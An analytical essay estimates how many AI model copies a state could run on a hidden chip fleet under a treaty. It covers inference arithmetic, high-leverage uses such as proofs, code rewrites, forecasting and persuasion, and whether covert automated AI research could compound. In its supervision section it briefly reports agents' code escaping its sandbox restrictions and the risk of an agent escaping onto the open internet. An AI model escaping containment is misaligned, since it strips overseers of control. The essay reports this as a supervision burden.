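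The consultancy's logs of its regular agents, which ran on a Claude model, help to explain this. Over 27 days in September 2026, the agents read 388.5 billion tokens and wrote 393 million. The system had already processed 96 per cent of the tokens they read, which left 36 new tokens to read for each one written. At LMSYS's speeds, an H100 would spend 15 times as long reading new tokens as writing. Averaged over both, it would write about 170 tokens a second, enough for three or four copies. This is an overestimate, because LMSYS used prompts of only 2,000 tokens.

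### Copies for each fleet

The low case is a tenth of the main case, to allow for longer texts, bigger models and older chips. The table shows both cases for the four fleet sizes from the estimate of hidden chips.

| Hidden fleet (H100-equivalents) | Copies, main case (20 per chip) | Copies, low case (2 per chip) | Tokens written per day, main case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 86 billion |
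| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 860 billion |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 200,000 | 8.6 trillion |
| 500,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 43 trillion |

Which column applies depends on the task and on which chips the state has. Smuggled H100s belong in the low case for any long task, and might fall below even that, while GB300s belong in the main case.

New chips also need less power for the same work, which makes them easier to hide. Nvidia reports 61,400 coding agents per megawatt on GB300s and 2,600 on the older H200s. If those figures are roughly right, a state could run tens of thousands of agents in a one-megawatt building that satellites would probably miss. Old records of chip purchases would then be a poor guide to how many agents a state could run, and inspectors should worry most about recent shipments.

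### What a training run implies about copies

Analysts sometimes estimate the number of copies from the other direction, starting with the chips that trained the model. Training costs about $6N$ FLOP per token: $2N$ to run the model on the token, and $4N$ to work out how each weight should change. A run on $D$ tokens therefore costs $6ND$. If the state then spends the same amount of computing on inference, it can process

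$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

tokens. The size of the model cancels out, because a bigger model costs proportionally more both to train and to run.

If $D$ is 15 trillion tokens, about what DeepSeek used to train V3, the state can generate 45 trillion tokens with the compute it used for training. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second for 2,000 hours, a normal working year, produces 360 million tokens, so that compute is enough for 125,000 worker-years.

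The realistic yield is lower, about 25,000 worker-years, because chips are less efficient at writing than at training. Training runs reach about 40 per cent of peak speed, while DeepSeek's service in 2025 used about 8 per cent to generate output, and reading and waiting took up the rest. Even so, a fleet of 10,000 H100s could train a model like V3 in about ten days and then produce 25,000 worker-years of text in the next ten, or around 900,000 in a year.

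A much larger estimate is common in discussions of AI risk. Holden Karnofsky (2022), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. Round numbers reproduce his result. If training takes $10^{30}$ FLOP and a copy uses $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, the same amount of compute could run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year.

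Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies comes from the length of the training run, since each copy takes a fairly ordinary amount of compute to run. At 50 tokens a second, $10^{14}$ FLOP per second corresponds to a model with a trillion active parameters, 20 times as many as Large 4. An H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed would run four copies, which is within the range in the table. But training a model of that size with $10^{30}$ FLOP would take about 170 quadrillion tokens, some 11,000 times as many as V3 had. Karnofsky relied on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated training compute from comparisons with the human brain. Much of the report assumed that a model might have to learn from tasks that each take a long time to finish, which multiplies the compute needed for training but not for running each copy.

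The estimate doesn't apply to a hidden fleet, because performing $10^{30}$ FLOP in a year would take about 80 million H100s, four times the world's present stock. Ord also cites a lower figure from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2024 expected that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. In the main case, those chips number at least 50,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which only a very large hidden fleet could match.

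The $3D$ rule underestimates how many tokens the training budget could generate if the developer also used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. The model writes huge numbers of tokens in these attempts, which takes compute, but $D$ doesn't include them. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the initial training, the total budget is $12ND$, enough to generate $6D$ tokens. It is safer to divide the total compute from all stages of training by $2N$. For a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on a model the size of Large 4, that gives about $10^{15}$ tokens, or 2.8 million worker-years before any allowance for inefficient writing.

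Reinforcement learning also tends to produce models that write much more before they answer, so a state may be able to generate more tokens but also need more of them for each task. If a state stole the weights, the compute used to train the model does not indicate how much the state has to run it. Estimates based on training can also mislead if the state trained its model on the answers of a better one, because that takes fewer chips than the model's quality would suggest.

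A state that trained its own model could have many chips left to run it. Exame reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 9,500 H100s. A state that did this in secret and kept the chips could run about 190,000 copies in the main case.

### When a task needs a hundred times the computing

All these counts assume that the model can do the job with an ordinary number of tokens. Ord considers what happens if developers get new abilities mainly by giving each task more inference. If the best answers take 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at full strength. The fleet of 10,000 could then run 2,000 tasks at a time instead of 200,000, or it could still run all 200,000 with each taking 100 times as long. At 50 tokens a second, a task of 70,000 tokens takes 23 minutes, and one with 100 times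 as many tokens would take 39 hours.

Ord also offers a rule of thumb for how far extra inference can make up for a weaker model. Ten times as much inference is worth about $10^{0.7}$, or five, times as much initial training. Suppose a rival's model had $g$ times as much training as the covert one. To match it, the state must multiply its computing per task by

$$m = g^{1/0.7}$$

If the rival's model had 10 times the training, $m$ is 27, and the fleet of 10,000 can work on about 7,500 tasks at the rival's level. If it had 100 times the training, $m$ is about 720 and the number of tasks falls to 280. At 1,000 times, it falls to ten. The studies that Ord draws on give exponents between 0.5 and 1, so making up for a tenfold gap in training could take from 10 to 100 times the computing. Ord also notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference, and that the gains are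 largest where a program can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming.

He concludes that weights become less worth stealing, because a thief saves the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for large-scale use. He bases this on a scenario in which training stays near the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, and all later progress comes from inference. Developers have since kept building bigger models. DeepSeek's grew from 671 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion, and Mistral's from 675 billion to 1.05 trillion, so a thief who takes the weights probably still gets some of the improvement.

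Ord also suggested that the first human-level systems might cost more than human labour. At current prices, AI appears to be cheaper than human labour for routine programming. Call Center Doctors accepted 5,610 changes that its agents made to its software. Tom's Hardware estimates that the tokens would have cost about $140,000, or about $25 a change, at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. The firm paid only about $1 a change through its flat-rate subscriptions. These prices are weak evidence about the cost of solving problems at the limit of what models can do, where Ord's argument is strongest.

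Ord and researchers at Epoch AI disagree about how long this burden lasts. Ord thinks that much of the recent progress from reinforcement learning comes from letting models write more, which users must pay for on every task. Epoch's researchers expect the extra cost of any particular ability to be short-lived, since later models achieve the same thing with fewer or cheaper tokens. Models with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In Lautier's figures, Large 4 scores 48 per cent on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, one point below the Chinese model GLM-5.3, but uses on average 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. The two models come from different companies and were released at about the same time, so the comparison isn't evidence of a trend.

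Epoch's answer applies only partly to a state with a covert model. Cheaper tokens come largely from better software for running models, and developers publish a lot of it. DeepSeek released its own such software, DeepInfer, in October 2026, although ServerNews reports that it doesn't support the H100's generation of chips. Using fewer tokens generally requires a better model, which means more secret training or another theft. Costs would fall more slowly for a state that can't risk either than for its rivals, so Ord's argument is stronger for a covert model than for the open market.

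### Why copies are not workers

A worker-equivalent, the number of copies or tokens that does the work of one skilled person, is a useful unit, but the worker-year of 360 million tokens is only a convention. No person writes that much in a year (it is about 270 million words), and nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a year of human thought. The numbers of copies in the table therefore can't be read directly as numbers of employees.

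Call Center Doctors' logs show that in 27 days its agents wrote 393 million tokens, which the convention counts as barely more than one worker-year, and had 5,610 changes accepted. To match that in a year, a programmer would have to finish more than 20 changes every working day, so on this evidence the token count greatly understates what the agents did. However, many of the changes may have been trivial, and the worker-year figure ignores the tokens the agents read, nearly a thousand for each one they wrote.

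Unreliable copies bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If a copy gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. The state can run the task several times, but that helps only if it can tell which attempt succeeded. It is easy to check whether a program crashes, but hard to check a forecast of how a rival government will react to a crisis. A thousand copies of the same model may also all make the same mistake in such a forecast, whereas a thousand analysts would disagree with one another.

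People also have to supervise the copies. When Call Center Doctors tested its rented server, its reviewers repeatedly found ways for the agents' code to escape its restrictions. The firm never let DeepSeek's model write code, and used it only for 48 to 64 reviewers that could read files but not change them. A state has more at stake, because an agent that escapes onto the open internet might reveal the whole programme. If one person can supervise 50 copies, the 200,000 copies in the main case for 10,000 chips would need 4,000 supervisors who all know the secret, so many states would run short of trusted people before they ran short of chips.

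## Uses that need only a few copies

With 100 hidden H100s, few enough to fit in a shipping container, a state could attempt dozens of hard research problems in a week or rewrite a large piece of software in about a month. If one such result could change the balance of power between states, no realistic limit on hidden chips would prevent a state from pursuing it. But few results so far would have that effect, and most of the obvious candidates also require something scarcer than chips.

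A use is high-leverage if one good answer has national value and the state can act on it without running the model again. A new way to break a rival's codes would qualify, because the state could then apply the method on ordinary computers. Translating every intercepted phone call wouldn't, because each call needs more inference.

### What a hard problem costs

Most records of long runs give the cost in dollars. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, $300 buys about 150 H100-hours. This conversion probably overstates the compute used, because the developer's price also covers profit and other costs, though a state that uses its chips inefficiently could need more.

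The best records come from mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models the same 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

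OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, in about 15 hours each. The other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a success rate of 3 per cent.

Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five solved problems at a cost of over $220,000. One of the other three is a conjecture from 1931. Astra had disproved it in the original run, but that solution didn't count because its cost, $405, was too high.

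The average cost covers problems of very different difficulty. Astra solved one in all six attempts, once for $47, and another in all four attempts, but 172 attempts at 56 of the others produced nothing. A state that would accept any important theorem can plan on spending about $10,000. A state that needs the answer to one particular question might pay $100, or might spend as much as it is willing to and still fail, and it can't tell which in advance.

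Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from better models and how much from more inference. Epoch AI had complained in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI companies disclose little about how they get their most impressive results.

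### A year of engineering in 11 days

Some high-leverage uses would be long engineering jobs. The best-documented example is in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the rewrite took 11 days. He ran about 50 automated workflows, at most four at a time with 16 copies of the model in each, so about 64 copies worked at the peak. Some copies wrote code, and others checked it for mistakes without seeing the writers' reasoning.

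The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, or 230 million for each engineer-year he thinks they replaced, which is reasonably close to the convention of 360 million tokens per worker-year.

The amount of computing is much less certain than the price. At $2 per H100-hour, $165,000 would buy 82,500 H100-hours. Running 64 copies for 11 days, with two copies per chip, would take 32 H100s, or about 8,400 H100-hours. Dividing the number of tokens by the speeds LMSYS measured gives only about 320 H100-hours, but LMSYS used short prompts and a model that may be much smaller than Claude. That token count also leaves out 72 billion stored tokens that the copies reread. Even the highest estimate is only about 34 days of work for 100 H100s.

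### Forecasts, intelligence and advice

A government would value a good forecast of whether a rival will mobilise or a currency will collapse, and it needs each forecast only once. AI systems have recently become about as good at forecasting as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between a team of the ten best AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from luck.

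Other comparisons broadly agree. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute cautions that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In Wilson's results, however, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot.

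Forecasting needs little computing. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the allowance for one attempt at an open mathematical problem is a million output tokens. If a state used that many on every forecast, a thousand forecasts would take a billion tokens. In the low case of two copies per chip, 100 H100s would generate them in 28 hours. More bots don't necessarily improve the forecasts. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots, the result was much worse than the top ten, because most of the extra bots were weaker.

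Intelligence analysis is mostly reading. At LMSYS's speed, an H100 can process a billion tokens, about 750 million words, in 43 hours. At a tenth of that speed, 100 H100s would take under five hours. That is enough to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents, such as a stolen archive. Monitoring a rival's communications requires running the model every day, so it isn't high-leverage in the sense used here, though the state could still do it for a few well-chosen targets.

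Strategic advice should take about as much compute as forecasting, because it consists largely of forecasting what would happen under each option. Whether AI will outperform people at strategy and negotiation is an open question.

### Persuading a few people

AI can also persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

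The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

A typical conversation took about 2,500 tokens of AI output, not counting any hidden reasoning. In the low case, an H100 could generate that in 25 seconds, so persuading large numbers of people would take few chips. A fleet of 1,000 H100s could generate the replies for ten million such conversations in about three days, though the state would have to get ten million people to talk to the model.

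For a state that wants to influence a few officials, this evidence is only suggestive. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which a minister is unlikely to do. The AI's advantage was also smaller among people who already knew more about the topic. And its effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. Persuasion is therefore most useful to a state when the target is about to make a single decision that is hard to reverse.

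The table collects these budgets. The first three rows convert prices at $2 per H100-hour, and the others use the slow token speeds above.

| Job | Recorded or assumed budget | H100-hours | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each of the 68 Erdős problems | About $20,000 | 10,000 | 4 days |
| All of Epoch's attempts at them | Over $220,000 | 110,000 | 46 days |
| The Bun rewrite | About $165,000 | 82,500 | 34 days |
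| 1,000 forecasts | 1 billion tokens written | 2,800 | 28 hours |
| Analysis of a large archive | 1 billion tokens read | 430 | 4 hours |
| 1,000 persuasive conversations | 2.5 million tokens written | 7 | 4 minutes |

The smallest practical fleet is therefore often one just large enough to hold the model, which is about 16 H100s for a model the size of Mistral Large 4. Those 16 would take six times as long as 100 H100s, but would still finish the whole Bun job in about seven months.

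### The case that a few copies defeat any limit on deployment

Nuclear deterrence relies on certain things being technically impossible. A country that loses its land-based missiles can still retaliate from submarines, provided its enemy can't find them. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities that could undermine deterrence once they cross a threshold. In its example, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and submarines that a navy expects to rely on for decades may no longer be safe from detection.

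According to the few-copies argument, if a threshold separates submarines that an enemy can't find from ones that it can, the first state to cross it gains an enormous advantage, however little compute it used. The state needs the key idea, which a few dozen chips running an excellent model might produce. Inspectors can't reliably find that few chips. A limit on deployment would then stop the state from running a secret economy of AI workers, but not from gaining that advantage.

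The enormous amount of existing AI output seems to support this view. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which in a single day can produce several times the text of every book ever written. They see no sign that this output has yet changed the foundations of national power, and suggest that AI may not be capable enough or that people may not have learned to use it. If AI isn't capable enough, a state would gain more from a better model than from more chips.

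I find it hard to dispute that if a use is high-leverage, limits on hidden chips won't stop it. But the submarine example doesn't show that such uses are common. It describes a whole field of science advancing for a decade, which would take large-scale research, new sensors and trials at sea. A better example of a use that needs only a few copies would be a method of analysing signals that finds submarines with sensors the state already has. The state could test the method on its own submarines and install it as software. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and if it doesn't, the state might still use a lot of inference searching for it.

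### Can the state recognise the right answer?

Astra's failures cost Adamczewski and Bloom little because Lean rejected every wrong proof automatically. Without a cheap check, the state would have to investigate each plausible answer. If an attempt costs $c$, checking its answer costs $v$, and a share $p$ of attempts succeed, the expected cost of a right answer is

$$C = \frac{c+v}{p}$$

If checking is free, each attempt costs $300 and two in 68 attempts succeed, $C$ is about $10,000. If checking each answer required a $1 million experiment, $C$ would be about $34 million, with inference still accounting for only $10,000. If each experiment took six months and the state ran them one after another, it would wait an average of 17 years for a success. More chips wouldn't shorten the wait unless they improved the success rate or let the model do some of the checking.

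Software is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than experimental science. Bun came with tests that made more than a million checks, so Sumner could tell at every stage how much of the new version worked, but 19 known faults still got through. If a state wanted a new program that had no such tests, it would have to write them first, and mistakes in them would let faults through.

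Even in mathematics, checking an answer can take more work than finding it. An OpenAI model solved another famous Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but Epoch AI reports that a later effort to put the proof into Lean produced 1.2 million lines of code. A state could have human mathematicians check proofs instead, if it trusted them with the secret.

Forecasts are harder to check because a government can't tell whether a single prediction is right until the event happens. It can test a system on hundreds of past or minor questions to learn how far to trust it. But good results on questions like Metaculus's on how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter may be weak evidence that the system can predict how a nuclear-armed rival would behave in a crisis with no close precedent. Advice is even harder to check, because the government never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

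### Does the answer need factories or years of testing?

A proof or a program is useful as soon as somebody has checked it, but a state with a weapon design must usually still make the materials, build the weapon and test it. This may take years and involve many people, which gives other states a chance to notice. A state with an existing weapons programme has already done much of this work, so the few-copies argument is more worrying when applied to an established military power than to a small state that has bought some chips.

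Organisations, like factories, can be slow to put a model's output to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on whether armed forces can absorb it. Even a perfect war plan is of little use if generals don't trust it, and they have more reason to distrust it if only a handful of people are allowed to know where it came from. This is less of a problem when a small group can use the answer on its own, as with a broken code. The same can be true of flaws found in a rival's software, though a long cyber campaign needs repeated inference.

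### Would a permitted model have done nearly as well?

A covert model gives the state an advantage only if the models that the agreement permits couldn't have found the same answer. Forecasting offers little such advantage, because the systems that compete with professionals run on language models that anyone can buy or download. Metaculus compared 65 of its own bots, which ran different models with the same instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, but DeepSeek's V3.2, whose weights are public, scored 7.2, and the margins of error overlapped. None of these bots made the top ten in the main tournament, where other teams had built better software around similar models.

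Forecasting software can make up for a weaker model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a claim that such software puts a system about nine months ahead of the model alone, and several people in the field thought the true lead was larger. If the nine-month estimate is right, a rival using good forecasting software with a permitted model could match a covert model that lacks such software and is less than nine months ahead. Secret information may matter more than the model or the software. *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a spring 2026 survey of people who build forecasting bots, suggests concentrating on how a bot gathers information, although some of the survey's correlations may be noise.

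A state also wouldn't need a covert model to flood an official with well-researched arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models, which already beat elite debaters, though a covert model might be more persuasive still.

The case for the covert model is stronger in mathematics. Astra solved two problems within the budget, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. A difference of two problems could be chance, but Astra solved both on every attempt, so its advantage on those two is probably real.

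This advantage may not last long, though. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem in another Epoch collection, three other models could also solve it at least some of the time, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models could make progress on the ten problems Astra solved before its release, once people knew which problems to try.

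The hard part may be knowing which of many questions can be answered now, and a state that keeps its discovery secret doesn't give its rivals that hint. An agreement that holds permitted models at a fixed level would also keep those models from catching up as fast as they do on the open market. A covert model's advantage on hard, checkable problems could therefore last longer under a treaty than the recent record suggests.

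### A checklist for proposed uses

Code-breaking is the clearest candidate for a use that gives a state a large advantage from only a few copies of a model. The state can test a method on its own messages and apply it with ordinary computers, and a permitted model might never find it. But such a method may not exist, and none of Astra's five Erdős results has an obvious military use.

1. Can the state act on the answer without running the model again? If it can't, estimate how many copies the continuing work needs.
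2. Can the state tell a right answer from a wrong one quickly and cheaply? If it can't, the limit is probably experiments or expert judgement, and the number of chips matters less.
3. Can the state use the answer with the people, data and equipment it already has? If it can't, inspectors may have a better chance of spotting the factory or the tests than the chips.
4. Would a permitted model fail even with good software and the same budget? If it would succeed, the covert model adds little, and neither finding it nor limiting its chips would remove the danger.

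## Estimating the compute for automated research

A state with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents could probably run as many AI research agents as Anthropic does now, using at most 15 per cent of those chips. It would still fall far behind a leading laboratory in experiments, because they need the same kind of chips and the laboratory has many more. AI research needs its own estimate because it could improve the covert model, and the improved model could then do better research. If that loop is strong enough, a small fleet might eventually catch up with much larger ones. Researchers disagree about how strong the loop is, mainly because they disagree about how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

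### Thinking and testing use the same chips

An AI researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, trains a model with that change, and measures whether it improved. If copies of the covert model come up with the changes, that work is inference. Testing the changes is mostly training, and both use the hidden fleet's compute.

In AI research, testing an idea often takes far more compute than developing it. Suppose a copy of the model writes a million tokens to develop one idea. This takes 2.8 H100-hours in the low case of two copies per chip. A small test might train a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule that takes $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 83 H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, about 30 times as much compute as developing the idea. A more convincing test, with 1 per cent of the compute that trained DeepSeek's V3, takes 23,000 H100-hours, more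 than 8,000 times as much as developing the idea. Tests in mathematics and ordinary software take much less compute and usually run on standard computers.

Testing changes on small models saves compute, but some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and others help only at large scale. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a state that had only enough compute for small tests would miss most of the improvements.

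The table divides the fleet of 100,000 in three ways. The last column uses the low case, because research agents work through long tasks.

| Share for inference | Copies, main case | Copies, low case | Chips for experiments | V3-sized training runs per year | Experiment time per copy per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 300 | 336 H100-hours |
| 50% | 1 million | 100,000 | 50,000 | 190 | 84 H100-hours |
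| 80% | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 20,000 | 76 | 21 H100-hours |

With 20 per cent of the fleet on inference, each copy can run four of the small tests a week. With half, it can run one a week, and with 80 per cent, one every four weeks. In that last case, a copy writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 120 million tokens between tests, which is a third of a worker-year by the earlier convention. The larger tests are scarce under any split. If half the chips do experiments, the fleet can finish about 52 of them a day, so each of its 100,000 copies would get one every five years.

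A state with a mixed stock of chips could do somewhat better by running the copies on H20s, which train models poorly, and keeping its H100s for experiments. But scattering the chips would hurt experiments more than inference. A container with 100 H100s would need ten days for one of the larger tests and more than two and a half years for a training run the size of V3's.

### What the laboratories run today

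Anthropic runs roughly 30,000 agents at a time on its own work. Running that many would take 1,500 H100-equivalents at 20 copies per chip, or 15,000 in the low case of two copies per chip. In the low case, a state with 10,000 chips could run 20,000 agents if it did no experiments. These chip estimates are too low if Claude is much larger than the models they are based on. If Claude needs five times as much compute per token, 30,000 agents would take 75,000 chips in the low case. The count of agents also doesn't distinguish those generating text from those waiting for a training run to finish.

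Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to rate the work, so the 26 per cent figure deserves some suspicion. The increase is more informative, provided the company rated the work the same way in both months.

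OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A state with 100,000 copies and only a few hundred trusted researchers would struggle to intervene that often. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

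In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The think tank IFP then reviewed the wider evidence. IFP separates software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments, from research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. The evidence of progress is stronger for engineering. On taste, IFP cites a project on an open problem in AI safety. Given five to seven days each, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers by 23 per cent. The gap is large, but two people are a very small comparison group.

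Research taste matters a great deal to a state that is short of chips. If a model can predict which one of a hundred ideas will work, the state can skip the other ninety-nine experiments. Engineering skill helps less, because a worthless experiment wastes chip time even if its code is perfect.

Using a simple model, the research organisation METR forecasts that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP does not treat this as a forecast of faster progress, because full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

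### Does cheap AI labour compound?

Economists often describe the trade-off between research labour $L$, here the copies, and experiment computing $K$ with the formula

$$R = \left[a\,L^{\rho} + (1-a)\,K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $R$ is the speed of research, $a$ is the weight on labour, and $\rho$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose $L$, $K$ and $R$ all start at 1 and $a$ is one half. If $\rho$ is negative, then adding copies without limit, on fixed experiment computing, raises $R$ only to $0.5^{1/\rho}$. At $\rho = -1$ research can never go more than twice as fast. At $\rho = -0.2$ the limit is 32 times, and at zero or above there is no limit. Two people can therefore agree that experiments constrain research and still disagree enormously about how much cheap AI labour would speed it up.

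The same formula roughly shows how to divide the fleet. If $\rho$ is close to zero and the weights are equal, the best split is half and half, but putting 20 or 80 per cent into inference makes research only a fifth slower. At $\rho = -1$, the same uneven splits make it just over a third slower. Unless the weights are very unequal, a state could get the split quite wrong without ruining its programme.

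Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, have made the best-known case that AI labour compounds. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI, or more capable ones, and those copies improve the software further. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and copies are the only input, progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips whenever $r$ is greater than 1. A state with a covert model could then accelerate its research without acquiring more chips.

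The need for experiments raises the value that $r$ must exceed. If copies and experiments matter equally, with $\rho$ at zero, and better software gives the state more copies but no more experiments, $r$ must exceed 2. Davidson replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that clever researchers would find ways to learn more from each one, for instance by testing on smaller models or stopping a bad run early. He also points out that algorithms have kept improving even though frontier models have grown so fast that laboratories can run fewer experiments near that size.

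Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, draws a different conclusion from the same history. Laboratories increased their computing power and research staff together, so it's unclear from the record whether more researchers would have achieved much without more chips. He expects limits on experiments and data to hold back a laboratory that automates its research without adding hardware.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, labour and computing could easily replace each other. Their second model accounted for the growing size of frontier models by considering how many experiments a laboratory could run near that size. In that model, labour and computing were complements, meaning that more of one was of little use without more of the other. Data on four companies over ten years can't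 show which model is right, but the paper does show that the disagreement is largely over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Tom Cunningham and others reported in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. If they are right, a state that ran current models on a hidden fleet today would make progress, but couldn't count on that progress sustaining itself. A covert model good enough to do the parts of research that people still do might strengthen the loop.

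If Erdil is right that experiments are the binding constraint on research, published results become more valuable to the cheating state. Each result saves the state from running an experiment itself, and the saving is a larger share of its compute than it would be for a rival with more chips. A treaty that required laboratories to publish their research would therefore help the cheating state most in this case.

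### The covert project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A* applies these ideas to a state that cheats on a treaty. In the scenario, as Hamamoto (2026) describes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their compute and pause training. Research restarts in 2030, with almost all of it in public view. AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field in 2035, and the parties hold it there for about five years while they work out how to build smarter AI safely. *AI 2040* puts the chance of such a deal at between 3 and 15 per cent.

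Brendan Halstead led the modelling of the covert project, which depends on four main inputs, the most important being compute. In the branch where China cheats, about half the world's chips do AI research, and the covert project's 500,000 H100-equivalents amount to one two-hundredth of that half. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team instead compared the cheater's compute with what the leading laboratories had before the deal, and put the limit at about one thirtieth. The two figures are consistent if a leading laboratory had around 15 million H100-equivalents.

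The estimate also depends on how close AI was to automating its own research when the deal began. The scenario starts about a year before the first automated coder, an AI that can do all of a laboratory's programming. One author considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal starts after that point.

The estimate also depends on whether the state can use permitted AI models for its covert research. By 2035 the treaty allows vast numbers of expert-level AIs, and a state that could secretly use them for AI research would need far fewer hidden chips for inference. The team expects monitoring of inference to make this very hard, but Hamamoto describes inference under Plan A as private. Both can be true only if inspectors can detect forbidden research without reading what the models write. If they can't, the covert project would have much more labour than the estimate assumes.

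The last input is how much progress leaks. One of the authors assumes that half of the progress under the deal comes from algorithms and data, and half from larger training runs, which don't help the cheater unless it steals the resulting weights. The leaked share of progress is then

$$\ell = 0.5\,x + 0.5\,w$$

where $x$ is the share of algorithmic and data progress that reaches the covert project and $w$ is the share of model weights that does. The table gives his estimates for three levels of secrecy. (His own column headings describe $x$ as the share defended, but the totals work only if it is the share that leaks.)

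| Policy on research | Algorithms and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all code and algorithms public | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Selected auditors see everything and publish redacted reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Researchers and auditors sealed off from the world | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

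The scenario uses the most open policy so that outside scientists can check whether new models are safe, even though this gives the cheater more than a third of the progress. To limit that share, the treaty steers developers towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms. If algorithms and data made up three quarters of progress instead of half, the cheater's share would rise to 53 per cent.

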